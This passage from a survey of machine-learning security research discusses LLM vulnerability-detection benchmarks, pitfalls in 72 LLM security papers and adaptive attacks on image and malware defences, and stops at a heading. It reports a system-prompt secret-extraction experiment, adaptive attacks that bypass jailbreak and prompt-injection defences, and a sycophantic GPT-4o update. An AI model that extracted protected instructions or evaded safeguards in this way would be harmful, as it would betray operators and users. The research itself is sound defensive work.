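*LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025), from Rieck's group in Berlin, also compares language models with a simple baseline on PrimeVul. The baseline was a conventional classifier trained on 23 standard code metrics, such as a function's number of local variables, depth of nested loops and number of memory allocations. It had an F1 score of 0.203. UniXcoder, the best of five language models that the group trained for the task, scored 0.207, a difference well within the variation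 between runs. The number of local variables alone was enough to reach more than 90% of the baseline's score. GPT-4o, which received instructions but no training for the task, scored 0.053, and random guessing scored 0.044.

Weissberg and colleagues then tested whether the language models relied on the same information as the metrics. They could reconstruct most of the metrics from the models' internal representations. Giving the models the metrics as extra input changed their F1 scores by less than 0.14 percentage points on average, so the metrics added almost nothing new. The models' predictions also correlated with the metrics. Finally, they compared versions of each function from just before and after neighbouring commits. Changes in the metrics accounted for 42% of the variation in how UniXcoder's predictions changed, 38% for PDBERT and 25% for LineVul.

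Weissberg and colleagues call this last result causal, but the experiment does not support a claim that strong. A real commit changes much besides the metrics, and they acknowledge that a hidden variable could affect both the metrics and the prediction. For the two largest of the five models, the metrics accounted for almost none of the change. They suspect that these models use other simple features, because deeper analysis should have produced better scores, but they did not test this.

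Metrics may have tied with language models because the models are shallow, or because the functions lack information that a better model could use. Weissberg and colleagues mention the second possibility, citing the work on missing context. Their experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations because every method received the same isolated functions.

### Retesting newer models

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, repeated the vulnerable-versus-patched test on 68 models, including much stronger ones. The table gives results for four of them on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. The last two rows show calculated results for programs that ignore the code.

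| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Both wrong | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% | 0.63 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 53% | 18% | 4% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10% | 41% | 45% | 3% | 0.52 |
| Always "vulnerable" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Coder got about the same share of pairs right, but their F1 scores were far apart because GPT-5.2 flagged nearly every function as vulnerable. Across seven models and six datasets, F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both versions in a pair (0.86) and only weakly with how often it got both right (0.16).

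The share of pairs with both verdicts right is not a fair score either, because a coin toss beats most of the models on it. A program that flags each function with the same probability *p*, regardless of the code, gets both versions right in *p*(1 − *p*) of pairs and both wrong in the same share. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share with both wrong from the share with both right, so any such program scores zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.16 on this measure and Grok 4.3 scored 0.22. The scores of 37 of the 68 models were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

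Newer models thus have some ability to tell the versions apart, but not much. Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity. In pairs of almost equal length, it typically ranked the vulnerable version as riskier 78% of the time. The verdicts of six of the same models ranked the two versions correctly in only 50% to 57% of all pairs. The models' internal activity therefore contained information about the difference that was missing from their verdicts.

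That difference may have little to do with security. The repaired version was longer in 87.5% of pairs, because programmers usually fix a flaw by adding code. When the repair had removed code, the inner classifier's accuracy fell to about 55%, so it had probably learned to recognise added code. The repaired versions' greater length might also explain CodeBERT's reversed predictions, if it treated longer functions as riskier.

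All these pairs still consist of isolated functions, and nobody measured how well human experts would do on them. The low scores are good evidence that a yes-or-no verdict on a single function is unreliable, whichever model gives it, but weak evidence about how the same model would do if it were also given the rest of the program.

### Supplying the context or asking for it

Risse and colleagues propose several replacements for the task. A classifier could be allowed to abstain, but by their count it would have to do so almost every time. It could judge whole files, which contain more context, but a warning about a file is less help in locating the flaw. It could judge a "slice", all the statements across a program that affect one chosen line, but someone would first have to choose a suspicious line, which is part of finding the flaw.

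A more direct remedy is to give the model the surrounding code. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* that models score low because they aren't shown it. In one of their examples, GPT-4o flagged a repaired function because a request for more memory might fail and return an invalid address. That can happen with the standard version of the request, but this program used its own version, defined elsewhere, which shuts the program down if the request fails. GPT-4o's answer counted as an error under the dataset's labels, although a human expert who saw only that function could have made the same judgement.

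Li and colleagues built 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, with context such as called functions and relevant type definitions. They tested 13 models and used another model to check whether each explanation identified the real flaw. The best, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67% accuracy, which is modest when chance is 50%. Models wrongly reported the old flaw in only about 10% of repaired versions, usually because they judged the repair incomplete. This low rate contradicts the claim that models cannot notice a patch. However, the scoring ignores false alarms about parts of the code unrelated to the known flaw.

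*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) presents evidence that simply adding more context does not solve the problem. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), Lira, Fonseca and colleagues likewise found no consistent benefit from adding the functions that call the code or the functions that it calls. In one group of vulnerable functions, GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 74% without context and 54% with the called functions attached.

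Their test also has a construct-validity problem, because every function in it was vulnerable. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would have had a perfect score, so Gemini 3 Flash's F1 scores of up to 0.99 are hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 Mini's decline with more context is hard to interpret for the same reason. The model may have become worse at finding flaws or less likely to flag any function, vulnerable or not, and the test would have needed harmless functions to distinguish the two.

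Lira and colleagues also checked explanations by hand, which is more informative. Given only the function, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified and explained the flaw in 93.6% of the sampled cases, so code without context can evidently contain strong clues. But the flaws were already public, so the model may have seen some of them in training, and the check does not measure how often it would invent a convincing flaw in harmless code.

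Risse and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is for a model to output the conditions under which a function would be dangerous, instead of labelling it as vulnerable or not. A person or another program can then check whether those conditions arise. Böhme has since worked on this approach in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026), which describes Creed, a set of instructions that directs a language model to work out what a function does, what its programmer assumed, whether the assumption is reasonable and when it would fail.

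One of their examples is a login function that returns the same error for an unknown user and a wrong password, so that outsiders cannot learn who has an account. But the function performs a slow calculation only if the account exists, so the response time can reveal whether it does. Creed identified the assumption that the two cases look alike and the condition under which it fails.

Liu and Böhme tested Creed with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 flaws in ten programming languages. They chose flaws made public between September 2025 and March 2026 to reduce the chance that the model had seen them in training. Creed explained 39 of the flaws. For 33 of the 50, it reported the flaw in the vulnerable version of the code and not in the repaired one. With a plainer prompt asking it to act as an expert, the same model did this for 27.

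Even 27 of 50 is far above the shares in Cichoń and Dmitruk's table. The comparison is rough because the models, languages and pairs differ, but the scoring probably has a large effect too. Liu and Böhme check only whether the known flaw is among the findings. A model that reports some flaw in every function can therefore still get a pair right, though it would fail every pair in a yes-or-no test.

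The drawback is extra reading. Creed produced 310 findings, about eight for each known flaw that it explained. Liu and Böhme checked the first finding for each function by hand and judged 37 of the 50 correct, including 14 real flaws other than the expected one. Of the 13 false alarms, ten described a danger that code elsewhere in the program already prevented. Missing context was still the main cause of error, but the reader now knew which condition to check.

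Some of these flaws seem to depend less on context than the 151 in the earlier study. For example, a function in the web software PublicCMS cancelled a payment after checking that it belonged to the right site and was in the right state, but not who owned it. Liu and Böhme regard such a mistake as a flaw regardless of the surrounding code. The earlier finding that every flaw needed outside context may therefore hold mainly for memory errors and similar flaws in C.

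The strongest evidence that Risse and colleagues propose is a test case that triggers the flaw in the real program. Producing one requires a system that can explore and run software, as AI agents did in 2026. *Antaeus* (2026) describes an agent that reads a project's complete code and records its purpose, users and exposed interfaces before another step examines single functions. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 used search tools to trace a known overflow through libxml2, a library of 335,000 lines, and proposed a repair. One session with a known flaw gives no success rate, but it shows how this task differs from labeling an isolated function. An agent with such tools can look up every caller of the TensorFlow Lite function, and one that can also run the program can try a zero and see what happens.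 Low scores on isolated functions are therefore consistent with 2026 models having found previously unknown flaws.

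## A review of 72 studies of language models in security

Researchers who use a commercial language model, unlike those who train their own classifier, seldom know what data it was trained on, and the company that runs it can change it without telling them. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how security researchers had coped with these conditions. The team included Arp and Quiring, who had worked on the earlier review of ten pitfalls, and Risse, who had tested vulnerability classifiers on repaired functions.

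The review covers papers from 2023 and 2024 at four leading security conferences and four leading software engineering conferences. Of more than 1,000 candidates, it includes the 72 whose main contribution depended on a language model. In 34 of these, researchers applied models to security work, such as finding or repairing flaws. The other 38 concerned the security and safety of the models themselves.

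Fifteen reviewers divided up the papers so that two reviewed each one. The two worked separately, compared their judgements, and took any disagreement they couldn't settle to a larger group. For each of nine pitfalls, they chose one of six labels. "Present" meant the pitfall affected the whole study, and "partly present" meant it affected some of it. "Likely present" meant the reviewers had good reason to suspect the pitfall but no explicit evidence. The other labels were "not present", "does not apply" and "unclear from text". The reviewers also noted whether the paper discussed the pitfall.

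### Nine pitfalls, from training data to evaluation

Developers gather much of the training text for language models from the internet, including sites such as GitHub where anyone can upload code. An attacker can plant harmful examples there, which is called data poisoning. The reviewers looked for studies in which researchers trained a model on such data without checking it. Label inaccuracy arises when researchers have a language model label their data, or judge whether an attack worked, and don't verify its answers.

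In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text. If that text includes test items that researchers later use, the model may remember the answers instead of working them out. This is called data leakage. Outsiders can rarely rule it out because many companies no longer describe their training data in detail.

Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further for a particular task or style of answer, often on text that other language models wrote. Repeatedly training on such text can cause model collapse, in which a model's output becomes less varied and contains more errors. Fine-tuning can also teach a model spurious correlations, like those that let a word-counting program perform almost as well as the best vulnerability classifiers on two datasets.

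Two pitfalls concern the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Context truncation happens when the input exceeds this limit and the software cuts off the excess. Prompt sensitivity means that a small change in wording can greatly change the answer. A study that uses one prompt for every model may therefore measure how well that prompt suits each model.

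Researchers commit the surrogate fallacy when they draw conclusions about models they didn't test. For example, they might attack a small open model and claim that the attack also works on OpenAI's GPT models. A paper has model ambiguity when it doesn't identify the model precisely enough for someone else to use the same one.

| Pitfall | Papers with "present" | Papers with "partly" or "likely present" | Papers that discussed it |
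|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 3 | 18 | 0 |
| Label inaccuracy | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Data leakage | 15 | 32 | 10 |
| Model collapse | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Spurious correlations | 4 | 18 | 2 |
| Context truncation | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity | 13 | 10 | 5 |
| Surrogate fallacy | 14 | 20 | 5 |
| Model ambiguity | 53 | 9 | 0 |

The totals for data poisoning and model collapse come from a conference talk by Evertz and colleagues, and the other figures come from the paper itself. All 72 papers had at least one pitfall fully or partly present. The reviewers found 261 instances, of which the papers discussed only 41 (15.7%).

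The finding that every paper had at least one pitfall depends heavily on model ambiguity, which was fully present in 53 papers (73.6%) and partly present in nine. The reviewers marked it "present" if even one identifying detail was missing. Only ten papers avoided it, and each of those had at least one of the other eight pitfalls.

A paper with a pitfall can still reach a correct conclusion. For example, a paper that names its model only as "GPT-4" may report an accurate result, but nobody can check it. Evertz and colleagues did not disclose which papers had which pitfalls, to avoid harming reputations, so outsiders cannot check how they labeled individual papers.

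On average, papers on repairing flaws had 27.8% of the nine pitfalls in full, compared with 23.7% for papers on finding flaws and 15.3% for papers on fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. The figure for fuzzing may be lower because researchers can confirm a crash without relying on a dataset's labels or a model's evaluation.

### Different models under one name

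Evertz and colleagues tested whether a missing version number matters by rebuilding a published detector of hateful posts on the social network X. Its developers had reported using GPT-4 without giving the version. OpenAI offers dated versions of its models, called snapshots, and the team ran the detector with three of them.

| Snapshot | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.7% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
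| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.2% | 95.5% | 41.0% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.5% | 88.1% | 61.5% |

The detector found twice as many of the hateful posts with the first snapshot as with the second, but it also raised more false alarms. The models seem to have applied different definitions of hate. gpt-4-0613 classified an obscene insult aimed at an unvaccinated person as hate, while gpt-4.1 classified it as only toxic because it didn't incite violence or hatred. A more tailored prompt could probably narrow the gap, as the team acknowledges.

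The choice of snapshots makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because GPT-4.1 is a separately named product and the paper elsewhere lists gpt-4-0125-preview under GPT-4 Turbo. Still, a reader who sees only "GPT-4" in a paper cannot tell how strictly that paper uses the name.

In another experiment, the team put a secret key in a model's instructions, told the model to keep it confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and another in 16.1%. Three snapshots of GPT-4o revealed it in between 0.1% and 1.0% of attempts. The measured resistance of open models, which anyone can download, also varied by build.

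Someone who had tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo would have greatly overestimated the risk for GPT-4o, which is an example of the surrogate fallacy. The same caution applies to these experiments, because all the models tested are old by the standards of late 2026. Evertz and colleagues call their results "illustrative lower bounds". The results are illustrative, but the experiments don't show that the effects would be at least as large in other models.

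Naming the exact snapshot helps only while the snapshot exists. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models due for withdrawal, gave 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0125-preview. A later *Deprecation notice* gave 23 October 2026 for gpt-4-0613. So outsiders can presumably no longer repeat the hate-speech comparison through OpenAI's standard service.

A company can also change the system behind a snapshot that is still available. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) repeatedly sent one prompt to six OpenAI model names for two months. They recorded the "system fingerprint", a code OpenAI returned with each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. They collected 69,600 codes, and each of the four dated snapshots returned between 37 and 163 different ones.

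These codes don't prove that the models themselves changed, because a new code might reflect different hardware or software, and OpenAI has not published exactly what the codes mean. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes in the models' output instead. Every hour they sent each model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of its most likely next tokens, then compared each day's averages with the previous day's. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected undisclosed changes across 189 endpoints (online access points to a model) from ten providers. None were at OpenAI's own 19 endpoints.

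One of those 19 was the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 codes. The two studies covered different months, and Chauvin and colleagues set a threshold too high to detect small changes. Even so, the comparison suggests that many configuration changes hardly affect the output.

Researchers who use an open model avoid the uncertainty only if they run it themselves. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open models that companies hosted for customers, although such models seem to have made up most of the sample.

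Someone who wants to repeat a study needs its code and data as well as the identity of the model. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, began with 85 software engineering studies from two 2024 conferences. They chose 18 that used OpenAI models and had published code and data that looked complete. Only five were complete enough to run, so missing materials ended the other 13 attempts before any change in the model could matter. The team partly reproduced two of the five and could not reproduce the other three.

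### Test data in the training data

Data leakage was the second most common pitfall. The reviewers marked it "present" in 15 papers, "partly present" in five and "likely present" in 27, which makes 47 of 72, or 65%. Elsewhere in the paper, Evertz and colleagues put the total at 57%. No combination of labels gives exactly that figure. The closest is "present" plus "likely present", at 58%.

The most reliable figure is the 15 papers (21%) marked "present", though even for that label, under the instructions, reviewers could rely on what researchers widely assume about a model's training data. Arp and colleagues had decided doubtful cases in favour of the paper under review, so the percentages from the two reviews are not comparable.

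Reviewers also often disagreed about leakage. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.28 for leakage and 0.27 for the surrogate fallacy. It was 0.69 for model ambiguity, which is easier to judge because a paper either gives a version number or doesn't.

Evertz and colleagues measured how leaking test data into the training data affects a model's score. They fine-tuned a small language model, CodeT5+, on the vulnerability datasets Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, then repeated the training with a growing share of the test functions and their labels mixed in. Leaking 20% of the test data raised the F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the score continued to rise almost linearly as they leaked more.

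Memorisation would produce roughly this pattern. A model that scored 0.6 would score about 0.68 if it memorised the answers to a fifth of the test and did as well as before on the rest. But the experiment probably exaggerates the effect in commercial models. CodeT5+ trained on the leaked functions ten times, each time with the correct label, while a commercial model may have trained on the same code without labels for whether it was vulnerable.

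The team then looked for real leakage in seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They took 100 commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes) and 100 functions from PrimeVul, gave each model the first half of each, and asked for the whole. No model reproduced any of them, even when the team counted a 75% overlap in words as a match. The team also searched the web archives that OpenAI had listed as training data for GPT-3 and found no trace of the projects in PrimeVul, but this is weak evidence about newer models.

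Evertz and colleagues overstate these results when they call them strong evidence that leakage is unlikely in this case, because a model can benefit from text that it cannot recite. The results still cast some doubt on the 27 "likely present" labels, because PrimeVul contains public code from well-known projects, the kind of code that reviewers would have expected the models to have seen.

A more reliable precaution is to test a model only on items that became public after its training data ended. If a dataset contains both older and newer items, researchers can compare the scores on each. A marked drop on the newer items suggests leakage, unless those items are simply harder. (The paper has this backwards at one point, where it describes a drop as a possible sign that there was no leakage.)

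### Truncated functions and recycled training data

Fifteen of the 72 papers covered vulnerability detection, and eight of these used at least one model with a context window of 512 tokens or fewer. Evertz and colleagues measured the vulnerable functions in the same three datasets and report that about 49% were longer than 512 tokens, although the counts in their table give 50.5%. The share ranged from 42% in Devign to 65% in PrimeVul.

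For example, in a function from the database software PostgreSQL with a known flaw, the faulty calculation starts at token 692, so a model that receives only the first 512 tokens can find the flaw only by luck. In other functions the flaw may come before the cut, and the team did not measure how truncation affects scores. The 49% is the share of functions that lose some code, which is probably larger than the share of flaws that are cut off.

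Longer context windows have largely solved this problem for single functions. Only about 14% of the functions exceeded 2,048 tokens, and current models accept far longer inputs. Whole programs can still be too long, and a larger window doesn't help if researchers leave out the surrounding code that a model needs.

To study model collapse, the team fine-tuned a small code-writing model on 50,000 Python samples. They had it write 50,000 new samples, trained the next model on those, and continued for ten generations. They measured perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a given model. The output of later generations was increasingly unexpected to the original fine-tuned model, and it also varied more.

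This was an extreme case, because each generation learned only from its predecessor's output, whereas a paper could receive the label "present" for fine-tuning a model once on text from another model. The team also didn't test whether later generations wrote less secure code or missed more flaws, so the effect on security work is still unknown.

### What researchers should report

Most of the other pitfalls still apply to the closed models of 2026. Companies keep their training data secret and can change or withdraw a model, and a result for one model may not hold for the next. Results also depend on the prompt. Liu and Böhme found that the same model did better with their Creed instructions than with a plainer prompt.

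Evertz and colleagues accept that researchers cannot avoid every pitfall, and ask them to disclose those that remain. Their main requests are:

- **Model:** Give the exact identifier, the date of access, and whether the study used the programming interface or the website. For an open model, give the source, the revision, the level of compression and any fine-tuning.
- **Prompt:** Publish the prompt and explain how it came about. If possible, adapt it to each model, or at least try several wordings and report how much the results change.
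- **Labels:** If a language model labelled the data or judged the results, have several people check a sample and report how often they agree.
- **Training and test data:** Check whether the test data were public before the model's training ended. State how much of any fine-tuning data came from language models, and whether an attacker could have tampered with it.
- **Input length:** State the context window and the share of inputs that exceed it.
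- **Shortcuts:** Change details that should not matter, such as variable names, and see whether the model's answers change.
- **Claims:** Limit conclusions to the models tested, unless the sample is broad enough to support more.

Some of these requests take real work, but model ambiguity, the most common pitfall, is also the easiest to reduce. Researchers mostly need to write down details they already had during the experiment. With a precise record, readers can tell when two studies used different models, but not when a company changed a model without renaming it. Ristea and Mavroudis give the example of April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, and the model's name stayed the same throughout.

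The review discusses two technical remedies. A company could run its model on secure hardware that signs every answer with proof of the exact configuration, but this requires the company's cooperation and equipment that hardly exists yet at that scale. Outsiders could instead send regular test prompts and watch for changes in behaviour. This gives only a probability that the model is still the same, and a company that recognised the prompts could hide a change. The method that Chauvin and colleagues used costs only about $0.14 a year per model, but it works only where the provider reveals token probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large model marketplace did so.

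## Defences tested against attackers who adapt

Researchers who propose a defence for a machine-learning model often test it by counting how many known attacks it stops. Even an accurate count can overstate how much protection it gives, because those attacks predate the defence. An attacker who finds out how the defence works can look for inputs it handles badly.

Most of the evidence about this problem comes from image classifiers. Someone can alter a photograph so slightly that a person notices nothing, yet a classifier gives the wrong answer. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Many attacks search for one automatically, in small steps guided by information from the classifier. A defence can defeat such a search by correcting the wrong answers, or just by making that information useless to the attacker. If every attack in a test relies on the same information, both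 kinds of defence can get the same score. But the second kind leaves the wrong answers in place, and an attacker who searches in another way can still find them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker designs after the defence is complete, with knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defenders then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack to test it.

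An attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. A test can therefore expose a weak defence but cannot prove a strong one. Suppose a test has *N* inputs and several attacks. Let *c*(*a*(*x*)) be 1 if the classifier is still right after attack *a* has altered input *x*, and 0 if it is wrong. Let *R* be the true robustness, the share of inputs that no permitted alteration can make the classifier get wrong. Then

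*R* ≤ (1/*N*) Σₓ minₐ *c*(*a*(*x*)) ≤ minₐ (1/*N*) Σₓ *c*(*a*(*x*)).

The expression on the right is the classifier's score against the single attack that fools it most often. Athalye and colleagues suggest reporting the middle expression, which uses the most damaging attack for each input. If one attack fools the classifier on 40 of 100 images and another fools it on a different 40, the classifier scores 60% against each attack but only 20% against someone who can use both. The true figure may be lower still, because nobody has tried every possible attack, and only a mathematical proof can guarantee a minimum.

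### Two re-evaluations of image defences

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers had claimed that all nine withstood an attacker with full access to the model. Under the developers' own threat models, six defences failed completely, one failed partly, and two kept their claimed robustness. The seven that failed had, by design or by accident, made the model's errors harder to find with the usual search without removing them.

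The two defences that withstood the re-test had been published with more modest claims. Both relied on adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier to label adversarial examples correctly. One classified 47% of altered images correctly and the other 15%, even though the second was tested on smaller alterations. One of the failed defences, combined with adversarial training, had scored 80% in its developers' own test. In the re-test it scored 30%, less than the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone, so a reader who relied on the published scores would have picked the weaker defence.

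Developers then began to test more of their new defences against adaptive attacks. The share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences. Developers had already tested almost all of these defences against adaptive attacks, but none kept its claimed robustness, and most added no robustness at all.

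Tramèr and colleagues chose papers that illustrated different ideas, so their success against all thirteen defences is not an estimate of how often published defences fail. However, they did not select the papers by result, and they published every evaluation. All but one of the teams that developed the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply. The failures do not rule out the underlying ideas, since a better version of one might still help.

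Many of the developers' adaptive tests had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without considering how to change it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. Athalye and colleagues had provided a checklist of five warning signs that a defence was only obstructing the search, and cautioned that it might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that researchers had begun to treat a defence without those signs as sound, and argue that the checklist cannot establish this.

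*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same weakness in language-model defences. It describes stronger adaptive attacks that bypass defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions planted in text that a model reads).

### Altered numbers and altered programs

Applying these results to malware detection requires care. An altered set of pixel values is still an image, so a tester who changes an image classifier's numerical input has also made something an attacker could use. But a malware attacker has to supply a working program, as Eisenhofer pointed out. Drebin, for example, represents an Android app as a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a certain permission. A tester can switch any entry in the list, even if no working malware would produce the resulting list.

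Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints on a real attack:

- The attacker must have a practical way to make the change.
- The program must keep its original behaviour.
- The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive ordinary processing, such as software that strips out unused code.

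Changing a program's code to switch on one feature usually switches on others too, and some of those may make the program look more suspicious.

A robustness score based on altering a malware detector's numerical input can be too low, because it counts evasions that no working program could achieve. It can also be too high, because testers usually limit how many numbers the attacker may change. That limit comes from image research, where a large change would be visible. Nobody looks at a malware detector's numerical input, so a real attacker can change as many features as possible without breaking the program.

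A 2025 competition tested the same Android detectors both ways. The figures come from *DeepTrust*, by Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), who developed the detector of that name. Each figure is the share of malware that a detector caught when an attacker could change up to 100 features. SecSVM is a hardened version of Drebin that spreads its weights over more features. C-PCT is a neural network designed to keep its correct verdicts when its developers update it.

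| Detector | Unaltered malware | Altered numbers | Altered apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| SecSVM | 75.4% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| C-PCT | 59.2–59.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| Drebin | 77.3% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

DeepTrust looked badly broken in one test and almost unaffected in the other. C-PCT did worse than SecSVM when the numbers were changed, but three times as well as SecSVM when the apps themselves were changed.

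The tests differed in more than the type of change. The attacker who altered numbers knew the features and could see the detector's confidence after every attempt, while the attacker who altered apps knew neither the model nor its features. DeepTrust was also not an official entrant in the test with altered apps. It combines several neural networks so that an attacker cannot easily tell which one gave the verdict, which is meant to hinder a step-by-step search. Seven of the nine image defences also hindered the search, but attackers still got past them. The competition used standard attacks, so the 77.7% does not measure how well DeepTrust would withstand an attack built for it.

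Researchers disagree about which kind of test to run. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues that only changes to real programs represent the threat. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) uses numerical changes alone, partly because they are easier to control. Tests with numerical changes are useful for comparing versions of one detector, but they give a poor estimate of how much altered malware it would catch.

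Attacks are harder when the altered program must still work, but they are not necessarily rare. Pierazzi and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of the malware detectors Drebin and SecSVM and altered real apps automatically, in a few minutes each on average. Every app they succeeded in generating evaded both detectors, but they excluded apps on which their software had crashed, so the result does not cover all malware. SecSVM forced the attacker to change more features than Drebin did, but it detected only 4,108 of the 5,952 unaltered malicious apps in the test, while Drebin detected 5,330.

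### Hardening against a list of changes

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, repeated the comparison between fixed and adaptive attackers with real changes to Android apps. Their attacker, also called REPLICANT, is a learned model that practises on its own detector, then attacks a different one with access only to that detector's verdicts. Across seven types of detector and 1,764 pairings of practice detector and target, it got 78.8% of previously detected malware past the target within 20 queries.

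They then hardened the detectors with adversarial training and tested them against attackers with full access. After training on examples from an older attack, that attack succeeded 35.6% of the time and REPLICANT 62.4%. The gap was far wider for one detector, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), which the older attack beat in 7.8% of cases and REPLICANT in 77.4%. Testing it only against the attack used in training would have made it look nearly secure. Training on REPLICANT's examples worked much better, with REPLICANT succeeding 9.9% of the time and the older attack 16.3%.

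Even that protection depended on which changes the attacker could make. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors on only half of the available changes. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when it used the same half and 91.3% when it could use all of them. Similarly, the vulnerability classifiers described earlier had mostly learned to ignore the particular edits in their training data. McFadden and colleagues add that their success rates are not an upper limit, since a different set of changes might work better.

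Regular retraining on both new malware and altered malware looked more promising. It kept the attackers' success rate below 1% over three years of newer apps and was nearly as accurate as ordinary retraining. But the attackers kept using the tactics they had learned at the start, so the result does not show that retraining can keep up with attackers who continue to learn.

### What recorded attackers do

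Apruzzese and colleagues question whether defenders should worry about attackers like REPLICANT. In 2022 they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then examined a month of records from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector's image classifiers.

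The attackers used simple tricks, such as blurring, cropping or stretching a company's logo, or leaving out its name. Phishers have used some of these for decades. None of the pages appeared to need the calculations that papers on adversarial examples assume attackers do, although nobody can prove how an attacker made a given page.

A more serious limitation is that the sample contains only pages the detector was uncertain about. A fully successful attack would have made the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would never have reached the analysts. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks were common in 2022, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones were absent.

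Apruzzese and colleagues also describe how Facebook handled spam. One layer checked for automated activity, another for fake or stolen accounts, and another for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users. Classifiers examined the content only after these checks. A blocked spammer usually could not tell which layer was responsible, and the same post could get different responses at different times. An attack that sends thousands of test queries would probably fail at the first layer, however well it worked against the classifier.

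They conclude that a threat model should cover the whole system and include costs. The defender estimates how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker would gain with what the attack would cost. The defender then combines that likelihood with the potential damage to estimate the risk, and weighs the risk against the cost of a countermeasure. On this view, it may not be worth defending against a devastating attack that nobody has reason to launch.

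Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar argument in a 2022 Twitter discussion that they reproduce. He wrote that plenty of ordinary malware already got past detectors, so "why prioritize this one?" He thought the main effort in an attack was building a tool that produces varied malware without leaving a recognisable trace. He expected Sophos to block a published attack within hours if someone used it on a large scale.

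Even simple tactics can defeat detectors. In a 2020 contest, a team that included Rieck and Arp built the winning malware detector, which had a layer to counter attackers who probe it and adapt. It stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted, but the winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past every detector with a simple, known technique. The 77% is an average over all contestants, so it doesn't show how well the detector works against the best attackers, which is what a defender needs to know.

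An adaptive attacker, then, need not be sophisticated. Tramèr and colleagues likewise found that their successful attacks were simpler than those the developers had tried. Researchers do disagree about how much an attacker's costs matter. Athalye and colleagues say that artificially limiting an attacker's computing power is not meaningful, because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one adds no robustness. Apruzzese and colleagues hold that the whole purpose of security is to raise the attacker's costs. Both can be right, because months of expert work might deter most criminals even though nine extra seconds of computing deters nobody.

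### Whether rare attacks will become common

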